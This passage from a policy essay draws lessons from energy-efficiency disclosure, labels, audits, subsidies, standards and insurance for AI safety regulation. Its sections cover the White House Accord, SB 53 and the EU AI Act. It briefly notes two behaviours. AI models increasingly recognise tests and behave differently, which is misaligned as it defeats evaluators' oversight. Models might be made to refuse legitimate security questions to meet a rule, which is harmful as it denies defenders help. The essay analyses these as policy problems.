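The central estimates are surprisingly high for the effect of disclosing energy use in a few paragraphs of an annual report. In the evaluators' survey, only 25 per cent of the companies that complied said SECR had reduced their energy use. If those companies were typical in size and the others saved nothing, the companies reporting a reduction must have cut their energy use by about a quarter in 2021 to produce an average of 6.2 per cent. The cautious estimate implies a cut of about 9 per cent, which is easier to believe. Some firms may also have saved energy without connecting it to the rules. The evaluators ruled out the pandemic as the explanation, but 2020 and 2021 were still unusual years for comparing energy use between firms.

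If the effect is real, most of it probably came from inside the firms. About 61 per cent of complying companies reported more board interest in energy, while 26 per cent reported more outside pressure. The final sample in the meter analysis included no companies listed on a stock exchange, so shareholders reading the reports and selling their shares cannot explain the savings. The effect also seemed to weaken as reporting became routine. Several users of the reports complained that few figures had been independently verified and that companies treated the reporting as form-filling.

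US cities that require owners of large buildings to report their energy use have had similar results. Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls estimated in 2015 that such laws in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle had cut office buildings' utility spending by about 3 per cent. They thought this was probably because owners were paying more attention.

A rule that puts safety results in front of an AI company's directors might work in the same way, especially if the safety staff and the people who set launch dates rarely talk. But a company receives its electricity bill whether or not it must disclose its energy use, while a danger test happens only if somebody orders it. If a company must publish every test result but can choose which tests to run, the rule discourages testing, especially the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

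### Labels and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Labels tell buyers how much energy a product will use, which they cannot see for themselves. Their effect depends partly on what is printed on them. In a 2016 study, Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf ran an online experiment in which people chose between air conditioners. Some saw the standard US label, which is based on national average costs, and others saw running costs for their own state. The more accurate label moved spending on efficiency to states where people use air conditioners heavily or pay a lot for electricity, and where efficient models are therefore worth buying, but it did not increase total spending. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment did not measure energy use.

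An inaccurate label can do harm, and for years hardly anyone checked the accuracy of the best-known one, ENERGY STAR, a voluntary US government label for efficient products. In 2009 and 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 were approved, two were rejected and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

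One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and listed a refrigerator on its website within 24 hours. Real companies then saw two of the fake manufacturers on the list of ENERGY STAR partners and contacted them, wanting to buy their products.

The investigators had given figures that met the requirements, and for most products nobody checked whether the figures were true. The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Verification worked for two of these, where ENERGY STAR chose the specific firm that had to do it. For another, the investigators got past the requirement by certifying themselves that the product met a safety standard.

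Officials replied that they also tested products already on sale and that manufacturers reported each other's false claims. GAO had not examined those safeguards. At least one had some effect, since competitors' complaints had led to an agreement between the Department of Energy and LG over how to test LG's refrigerators. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme tightened its certification and enforcement after the report. From 2011, manufacturers needed an independent certificate based on tests in a recognised laboratory.

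AI models have no equivalent label, though one would help a travel agency choose a chatbot. Such a label would have to rely mostly on safety scores that developers publish about their own models, roughly as ENERGY STAR did with manufacturers before 2011. Independent laboratories would help, but their tests could still be misleading. GAO mentions earlier findings that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate its energy test. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AI models, which now more often recognise when they are being tested. This can happen even if the developer does not intend to cheat.

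### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. The researchers included Ryan, who also ran the energy audit trial in the same state, and Greenstone. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

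Auditors had a reason to be lenient, because a plant could take its business elsewhere after a bad report (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The low price of audits also suggested that many auditors were not taking the measurements. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000.

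The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Independent engineers also repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, usually within a couple of weeks.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
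| Repeat measurements that could affect the auditor | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, in which plants hired their own auditors, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors at the reformed plants reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than those under the ordinary system. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

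About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, a modest difference. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for readings far above the limit.

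Duflo and colleagues changed all parts of the system at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other. A higher fee without repeat measurements could have raised auditors' pay without making their reports more accurate, and repeat measurements would have done little to deter false reports if auditors still needed to please the plant to be rehired. A separate comparison suggested that the accuracy bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

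The pollution audits had more of their intended effect than Ryan's energy audits did. Owners were free to ignore the savings identified in an energy audit, but an honest pollution audit went to a regulator that could shut the plant.

### The AI rules in late 2026

AI companies now face a voluntary agreement in Washington, a state law in California and a set of duties in the EU. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

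In December the AI labs agreed on dates for their safety commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

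California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

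The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

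| Rule | Test | Publication of the result | Action on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company hires an auditor, but the dated promises name no test | None among the dated promises | Minimum internal standards and a board review |
| SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework describes | A summary, when it releases a new frontier model | The company must follow its own framework |
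| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Required | Results go to the regulator on request | The company must reduce the risks |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Required, usually with outside evaluators | A public summary where it would help to assess or reduce the risk | No release if the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |

Of the four, the Accord most resembles Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits. Each company hires its own auditor, and the dated promises include no repeat tests or central fund. In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) raised questions about enforcement before the White House had released the text. The Gujarat result does not prove that the Accord's auditors will be lenient. AI companies are far more visible than small textile plants, and an auditor who missed a danger that later made headlines might never be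 hired again. But credit rating agencies and accountants also had reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues cite their record as a reason to worry about auditors who depend on their clients.

The Gujarat study also suggests checking what the audit costs, which outsiders could do fairly easily. A fee too low to pay for serious testing would be a bad sign, and so would giving the auditor only a few days with the model. The companies could publish the fee and the length of access without revealing anything about how their models work.

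SB 53 has the same weakness as the British action plans, because the company writes the promises it must keep. A company that skips a difficult test breaks the law only if it had promised to run it, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the company's framework vague. Leading companies did weaken their promises to pause, but competition alone could explain that.

The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier invented example, the test was $0.9 million short of being worthwhile for the company with a costly delay, so a $1 million penalty would be just enough to change its decision if the penalty were certain. If the state had only an even chance of finding out, the expected penalty would be $0.5 million and the company would still skip the test. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could improve the chance of discovery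 because some of them would know about a skipped test.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring all three steps, though much of what companies report goes only to the AI Office. How the AI Office uses the reports will probably matter more than how many people can read them. The Gujarat audits also went to the regulator, and pollution fell because the regulator used them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under powers that the Act scheduled to begin in August 2026.

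### When more information would help

Information helps most when a firm does not know what it is missing. The Shandong firms that overpaid for electricity were in this position, and many companies that build products on AI models may be too. Bertoldi (2025) argues in *Energy-efficiency audits with specific focus on the industrial sector* that detailed information on savings, costs and risks can overcome several barriers and trigger investment. But adelphi found that lack of expertise was a smaller obstacle for European manufacturers than high costs, long paybacks and lack of time, although it was a bigger problem in smaller companies. A travel agency might learn a lot from an inexpensive check of its chatbot. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties are aimed at large developers that already employ specialists, which makes sense for preventing catastrophes but does little for the agency.

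Even a well-staffed AI developer can't know whether a new model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers until someone tests it, whereas a factory engineer can look up how much electricity a new motor uses. A duty to test therefore produces new knowledge, which is a better reason for having one than anything in the ESOS figures.

The energy and pollution evidence applies best where the firm knows something that outsiders do not. A government could copy most of the Gujarat system by assigning the evaluators, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a stored model stays the same while a factory's pollution changes from week to week. Judging accuracy would be the hard part. The researchers in Gujarat knew that 29 per cent of readings were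 false because they had a numerical limit and an instrument to measure against it. Two honest teams can test the same model and get different results because one is better at drawing out what it can do. A bonus for matching the second team's results could also lead evaluators to run the same easy tests. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, many more than the number of organisations able to test a frontier model in depth.

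Information has the least effect where everybody already understands the problem. Another report on the danger would not change the calculation for the hypothetical company that loses heavily from a delay. A compulsory test might change it if every developer had to spend the same three weeks on the test, because much of the loss comes from rivals who do not wait. Energy audits never had this effect, because a factory that stops production to replace a boiler loses the same output whether or not its competitors stop too.

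## Standards, subsidies, liability and insurance

When a firm turns down a worthwhile investment for reasons other than ignorance, the government needs a different tool from audits and labels. Allcott and Greenstone's rule is to address each failure as close to its source as possible. If a firm harms other people, the government should make it pay for the harm, for example through a fuel tax equal to the damage from burning the fuel. If the firm does not know what a measure is worth, the government should tell it, provided this can be done cheaply. Subsidies and minimum standards are second choices, for when information does not fully work or voters will not accept a tax.

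A policy aimed at the wrong failure can correct one decision and leave another one wrong. With a large enough subsidy for efficient cars, people would buy the right number of inefficient cars, but they would still drive too much because petrol would be too cheap. If the government raised the petrol tax above the damage from pollution, to make up for buyers who overlook fuel costs, people would buy the right cars but drive too little. Where pollution is underpriced and buyers also overlook fuel costs, Allcott and Greenstone recommend a tax for the pollution and a separate measure to correct the purchase.

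Standards can cost much more than a tax or carbon price per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In one simulation they cite, fuel-economy standards for American cars cost the economy $222 a tonne, while a petrol tax with the same effect cost $92. In another, standards for buildings, lighting and appliances cost $60 a tonne, while a carbon price cost $12. The US government at the time valued the damage from a tonne at about $21, so those standards cost more than the harm they prevented. But the $60 figure assumes that buyers already give energy savings their full weight (γ = 1). If buyers give the savings less weight, lower energy bills offset some of the cost.

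### Why a blunt subsidy wastes money

A subsidy that pays every firm the same amount will reach some that do not need it and others that were right to refuse the investment. In the earlier invented example, three of the AI companies could each spend $2 million on a pre-release test that would save them an expected $9.1 million. Suppose the government pays $1 million towards every test.

The government spends $3 million subsidising the three companies. The company that weighs its losses correctly would have run the test anyway, so the subsidy doesn't change its decision. The company that counts its future losses at 70 per cent of their value now runs the test, and gains $2.1 million from it even before counting the subsidy. The company that would lose $8 million from delay and staff time also runs the test, but its total cost is $10 million and it saves only $9.1 million. If nobody else benefits,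 that test wasn't worth running.

Allcott and Greenstone warn that subsidies for efficient appliances could leave society worse off if most buyers are environmentalists and homeowners, who tend to know about energy costs already. They would rather aim policies at the people most likely to overlook those costs. Some utilities, for instance, send advice to households that use more energy than similar homes nearby. National standards are also poorly targeted, because the benefits of efficiency vary by place. An efficient air conditioner is a better investment in Chicago than in mild Los Angeles, and US household electricity prices ranged from 4 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

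This problem is smaller for safety work that mainly protects outsiders. In the invented example, each extra test also prevents an expected $36.4 million of harm to other people. That makes even the third company's test worthwhile, although the $1 million paid to the first company still prevents no harm.

### What energy subsidies bought

American electricity companies have long subsidised efficient equipment for their customers. In 2009 they reported spending $2.255 billion and saving 76.9 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, compared with an average electricity price of 9.1 cents. More careful estimates put the cost at 5.0 to 6.1 cents, excluding what customers spent themselves. Allcott and Greenstone assumed that customers' spending added 70 per cent, which brought the cost to 8.5 cents at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 10.4 cents at 7 per cent.

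On those figures, the subsidised projects roughly broke even, and they cut national electricity demand by only 1 to 2 per cent. If firms and households were passing up large profits, the subsidised projects should have returned more. But the savings estimates did not come from randomised trials, so the true return could be higher or lower.

The calculation also assumes that none of the customers would have bought the equipment without help. Suppose 100 firms each collect a $500 rebate on a motor, and 60 of them would have bought it anyway. That is about the share of measures that British firms said they would have taken without ESOS, the compulsory audit scheme. The government pays $50,000 for 40 extra motors, or $1,250 each. The $30,000 paid to the other 60 firms is a transfer from taxpayers, not a loss to the economy, but it buys no energy savings. An evaluator who credited the rebate with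 all 100 motors would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5.

### Washing machines and minimum standards

A minimum standard takes the least efficient products off the market, so it works even when buyers never think about energy. When Houde and Spurlock published *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Improve Quality?* in 2015, such standards had been central to US energy policy for more than three decades. Critics have long suspected that manufacturers might meet the energy target by making products worse in other ways.

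Clothes washers became the notorious example for the complaint that efficiency standards make products worse in other respects. *The Hidden Cost of Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards* (Houde and Wekhof, 2026) found some support for it. After the major change in the standard, the quality of washers in respects other than energy efficiency fell or stayed the same, but better efficiency in the new models quickly made up for the loss. The overall quality of washers sold in the United States rose between 2001 and 2011, mainly because they became more energy-efficient.

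*Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?*, which covers the same market and years, finds that the price of a washer of a given quality fell over time, and that quality rose most around the dates when standards changed. Manufacturers also tended to introduce new models and drop old ones at those times.

*Measuring Energy Efficiency* (Miller and Fraas, 2020) is less favourable. In its case studies of clothes washers and another major appliance, problems with the machines made the savings smaller than the Department of Energy had projected. Miller and Fraas want evaluations to include running and repair costs. The two views may be compatible, since the price of a new washer is a poor guide to the cost of repairing it five years later.

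Heavier use offset only a little of the saving. Davis's *Durable goods and residential demand for energy and water* describes a field trial in which households given a free efficient washer did 5.6 per cent more washing. If the new machine used half as much energy per load, a household's total energy use for washing would still fall by 47 per cent.

### Paying a contractor from the savings

A firm may doubt that a project will work. A performance contract addresses this information failure by giving the risk to the contractor, who knows the equipment best. The contractor installs the equipment, often at its own expense so that the firm needs no cash up front, and is paid from the savings. If the savings fall short, the contractor loses money, so the firm does not need much faith in the engineers.

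To divide the savings, the firm and the contractor must agree on a baseline, the energy the firm would have used without the project. Suppose a factory used 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours a year before the work and 850,000 after it. At 9.1 cents each, the apparent saving is $13,650, and a contractor with an 80 per cent share gets $10,920. But if orders had fallen and the factory would have used only 900,000 without the project, the true saving was $4,550, less than half of what the factory paid the contractor.

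Metering a building before the work is safer than estimating its earlier energy use with a model. The Michigan auditors' software overestimated homes' earlier gas use by more than 25 per cent. If a home burned 100 units of gas before the work and 80 after, a contract with a modelled baseline of 125 would pay for 45 units of savings instead of the actual 20. The Michigan programme did not use performance contracts, so its results show a risk in setting baselines but not whether such contracts work.

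A prevented AI accident has no baseline of this kind. Suppose a safety contractor could cut an AI company's chance of a serious accident from 5 per cent a year to 3 per cent, at a cost of $2 million, and would collect a bonus after every accident-free year. The work raises the chance of a bonus by only 2 percentage points, so the bonus would have to be at least $100 million to make the work worthwhile. With a bonus that large, a contractor who did nothing would still collect an average of $95 million a year.

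By contrast, a company can count frequent errors before and after a change. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the insurer Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI tool that screens mortgages and covers the tool's performance. Similarly, a travel agency could pay for a safer chatbot according to how many wrong answers the chatbot gave in a month.

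### Minimum safety requirements for AI

Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes. In this model, setting a minimum safety level for the developer or its customers never reduces total safety investment and can raise it. But a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

As with the washers, companies may improve what a rule measures by making something else worse. A developer required to stop its model from writing malware could have it refuse most questions about computer security, including those from a hospital trying to defend itself. The next model might be better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, just as later washers made up for the earlier loss of quality. A danger the rule leaves out could get less attention for longer, because customers who complain about useless answers will not notice that danger.

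Regulators could measure a washer's electricity use with a meter, but they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Standards that require basic precautions, such as restricting who can copy a model's weights, might therefore work sooner than standards that set a maximum level of danger.

A common requirement also holds back a developer's rivals, which may be one reason a developer would ask for it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. A company that has already slowed down gains if the law slows its competitors too. That fits the racing explanation, but it doesn't show whether the checks would find the dangers.

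### Research that rivals can use

The case for subsidising safety research rests on spillovers, which are benefits to those who did not pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting models that behave well only during tests would cost $10 million to develop. It would be worth $4 million to the developer that funds it and $3 million to each of four rivals that read the results. The industry would gain $6 million overall, but no single developer would fund the work, because it would lose $6 million by doing so. A grant of a little over $6 million would make the project profitable for the developer.

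Trout argues that AI safety research is especially prone to this problem because ideas spread to competitors more easily than equipment does, and basic research has large upfront costs. Governments usually respond to these conditions with public research grants, which Trout calls essential here. Much of the field was very young in 2025, so plenty of basic work remained.

In a survey that Trout cites, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is the neglected part. But the survey only measures opinion, and experts often think their own field deserves more money.

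A safety subsidy could easily pay for work that companies would do anyway, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing refund policies. Trout points out that safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement, and a company claiming a tax credit would have an incentive to call its reliability work "safety". One safeguard would be to pay only for results that the company publishes, because a company that expected a competitive advantage from the work would then be more likely to keep it private and turn down the money.

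If AI developers are like the audited factories, which reacted more to a project's cost than to its savings, a grant towards the cost of safety work would encourage more of it than a later reward of the same value.

In Tsoy's model, the effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. If travel agencies already do some safety training of their own, only a subsidy to the agencies makes their chatbots safer. If they leave all the safety training to the developer, the subsidy has to go to the developer.

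### Where liability stops

Liability is the closest of these policies to a tax on harm. A company that must compensate its victims has an incentive to prevent accidents, and that incentive grows with the number of people who use its model. A fixed testing requirement does not create an incentive that grows with use, just as a fuel-economy standard does not make people drive less.

Liability should work reasonably well for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. The company survived and now knows what such a dispute costs. The IPO filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities. CSIS describes the opposite practice, in which AI suppliers cap their liability.

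Harm is often difficult to trace to an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware that exploits it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so cannot sue the AI's developer.

Some accidents, such as an AI system killing a million people, would be so large that the company could not pay the damages it owed. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for these cases, which a court awards on top of compensation.

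Punitive damages could help if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones. Suppose a careless practice has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no company could pay $1 trillion in damages. A court could instead add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, which at a 10 per cent chance also has an expected cost of $1 billion. The court would have to know the chance of catastrophe, however. If it were 0.01 per cent, the right addition would be $1 billion. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

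Governments have moved in different directions on liability. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed liability on some AI companies, and a year later signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive (Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). But the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects disputes over who will pay.

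### The case for a compulsory mutual insurer

An insurer loses money when an accident happens, which is the incentive the safety contractor should have had. Suppose the insurer would owe $2 billion after an accident, and the hypothetical pre-release test cuts the yearly chance of one from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The insurer's expected loss would fall from $100 million a year to $60 million, so it could cut the premium by up to $40 million for a developer that ran the test, which costs $7 million including delay. The saving would appear on the developer's bill that year, much as the saving from a new motor appears on a factory's, so even a company that gives little weight to future losses might notice it.

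Insurance can also make a company careless, since the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's analysis, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge the risky ones more, refuse to cover those that skip basic precautions, and pay for safety research.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has nothing to insure. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore warn that insurance alone probably will not make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

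The market is unlikely to provide catastrophe cover by itself. CSIS, citing press reports, says state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI's total cover is reportedly about $300 million. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

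Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, proposes making such cover compulsory. The company did not fund the research, but it could gain from a larger insurance market. The requirement would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. A developer could not use its own insurance subsidiary, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent.

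After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the leading developers can afford.

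The model for this is nuclear power. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, an ordinary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered operators for harm to the public. Operators then realised that they were "hostages of each other", since one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice, and a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself.

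It was never purely voluntary, because the federal regulator could close a plant. The institute once got two senior executives of a plant's owner fired by passing damaging information to the regulator. The accident, the regulator and the mutual all put pressure on operators in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the mutual achieved.

From 1975, US law required every nuclear plant operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after the accident. According to Trout, operators did not form a mutual insurer or police each other effectively until they had been through a major accident and were paying premiums in advance. Perhaps paying premiums now changed their behaviour more than the possibility of paying later, but the shock of Three Mile Island could explain the change just as well.

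A mutual would also reduce the spillover problem. If all five developers in the research example belonged to it, they could share the $10 million cost and together receive the full $16 million benefit. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar mutual that would also have members review each other's incidents. Dattani co-founded an AI insurer, so both advocates cited here have a commercial interest in the idea. Trout concedes that a mutual would probably not pay for entirely new and speculative ways of building AI, because these would not benefit its members' existing products.

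Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays whatever the industry's normal practice is. Shavell's result supports negligence for companies with few assets, but compulsory insurance would weaken that argument by making more money available for victims.

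Even a good mutual insurer would have a limited stake. With $2 billion at risk, it would want to prevent a catastrophe, but it would lose the same amount whether the damage came to $2 billion or $2 trillion.

### What happened in cybersecurity

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can do this job, because insurers have already failed at a similar one. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them.

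The cyber insurance market grew, but discounts for better security mostly did not appear. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, explain that insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same as before.

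Insurers also lacked data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. Even their own claims files were incomplete, because the lawyers they hired sometimes left out details of failed safeguards in case a plaintiff obtained the files. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without doing much to prevent attacks, and expect the same with AI. They would rather the government require audits, tests and incident reports from the start.

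Tech Policy Press gives a more favourable account of the same history, in which nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (asking users for a second proof of identity as well as a password) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers often demand it, but note that companies may forget to switch it on for old accounts. On this evidence, insurers can spread a simple precaution that experts already recommend, but they are much worse at finding out which precautions work or checking that companies have applied them well.

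Trout replies that a crude premium is still useful. If the premium rises with the size of a company's operations, the company has to consider the risk before expanding, even if the insurer cannot tell how careful the company is. An insurer can also make particular precautions a condition of cover.

The proposed mutual would avoid some of the problems of cybersecurity insurance. A cybersecurity insurer with thousands of customers cannot send engineers to each one, and it may lose customers to competitors if its questions are too intrusive. A mutual with a handful of large members and no competitors could inspect each member thoroughly. It would still lack data, because inspections cannot supply a history of AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from, but their engineers had a much better idea of what a safe plant looked like. For now, an AI insurer could probably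 enforce access controls and the monitoring of AI agents, but it would have to guess how much to discount premiums for a good danger test.

Compulsory incident reports would help with that, and they would complement insurance. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents partly because insurers need one to set prices. It also wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the one for nuclear power.

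### The policies compared

The table sets each policy against the failure it treats. The last column is an inference from the energy record and the AI proposals.

| Policy | Failure it treats | Record in energy | Condition for it to work in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on harm: a fuel or carbon tax, or liability | Externality | In simulations, $12 to $92 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, against $60 to $222 for standards | Victims can trace the harm, and the company can pay for it |
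| Audits, labels and disclosure | Information failure | Free audits led to little investment in Gujarat; disclosure may have cut British firms' energy use by a few per cent | Somebody who can act on the result lacks it now, and the auditor does not depend on the company |
| Minimum standards | Investment inefficiency that information has not cured | US washers improved overall after a temporary loss of other qualities; one evaluation found smaller savings than projected | Regulators can measure the danger or check the precaution, and the rule covers rivals too |
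| Subsidies | Investment inefficiency; spillovers from research | US utility programmes roughly broke even | The money pays for research that the company would not have done anyway and that others can use |
| Performance contracts | Information failure about savings; lack of cash | Depends on the baseline; software set it more than 25 per cent too high in Michigan homes | The failures are frequent enough to count before and after |
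| Compulsory catastrophe insurance through a mutual | Judgment-proofness; neglect of rare losses; spillovers | No counterpart in energy efficiency; nuclear operators improved safety after forming a mutual, under a strict regulator | The law makes developers liable, and inspectors can tell safe practice from unsafe |
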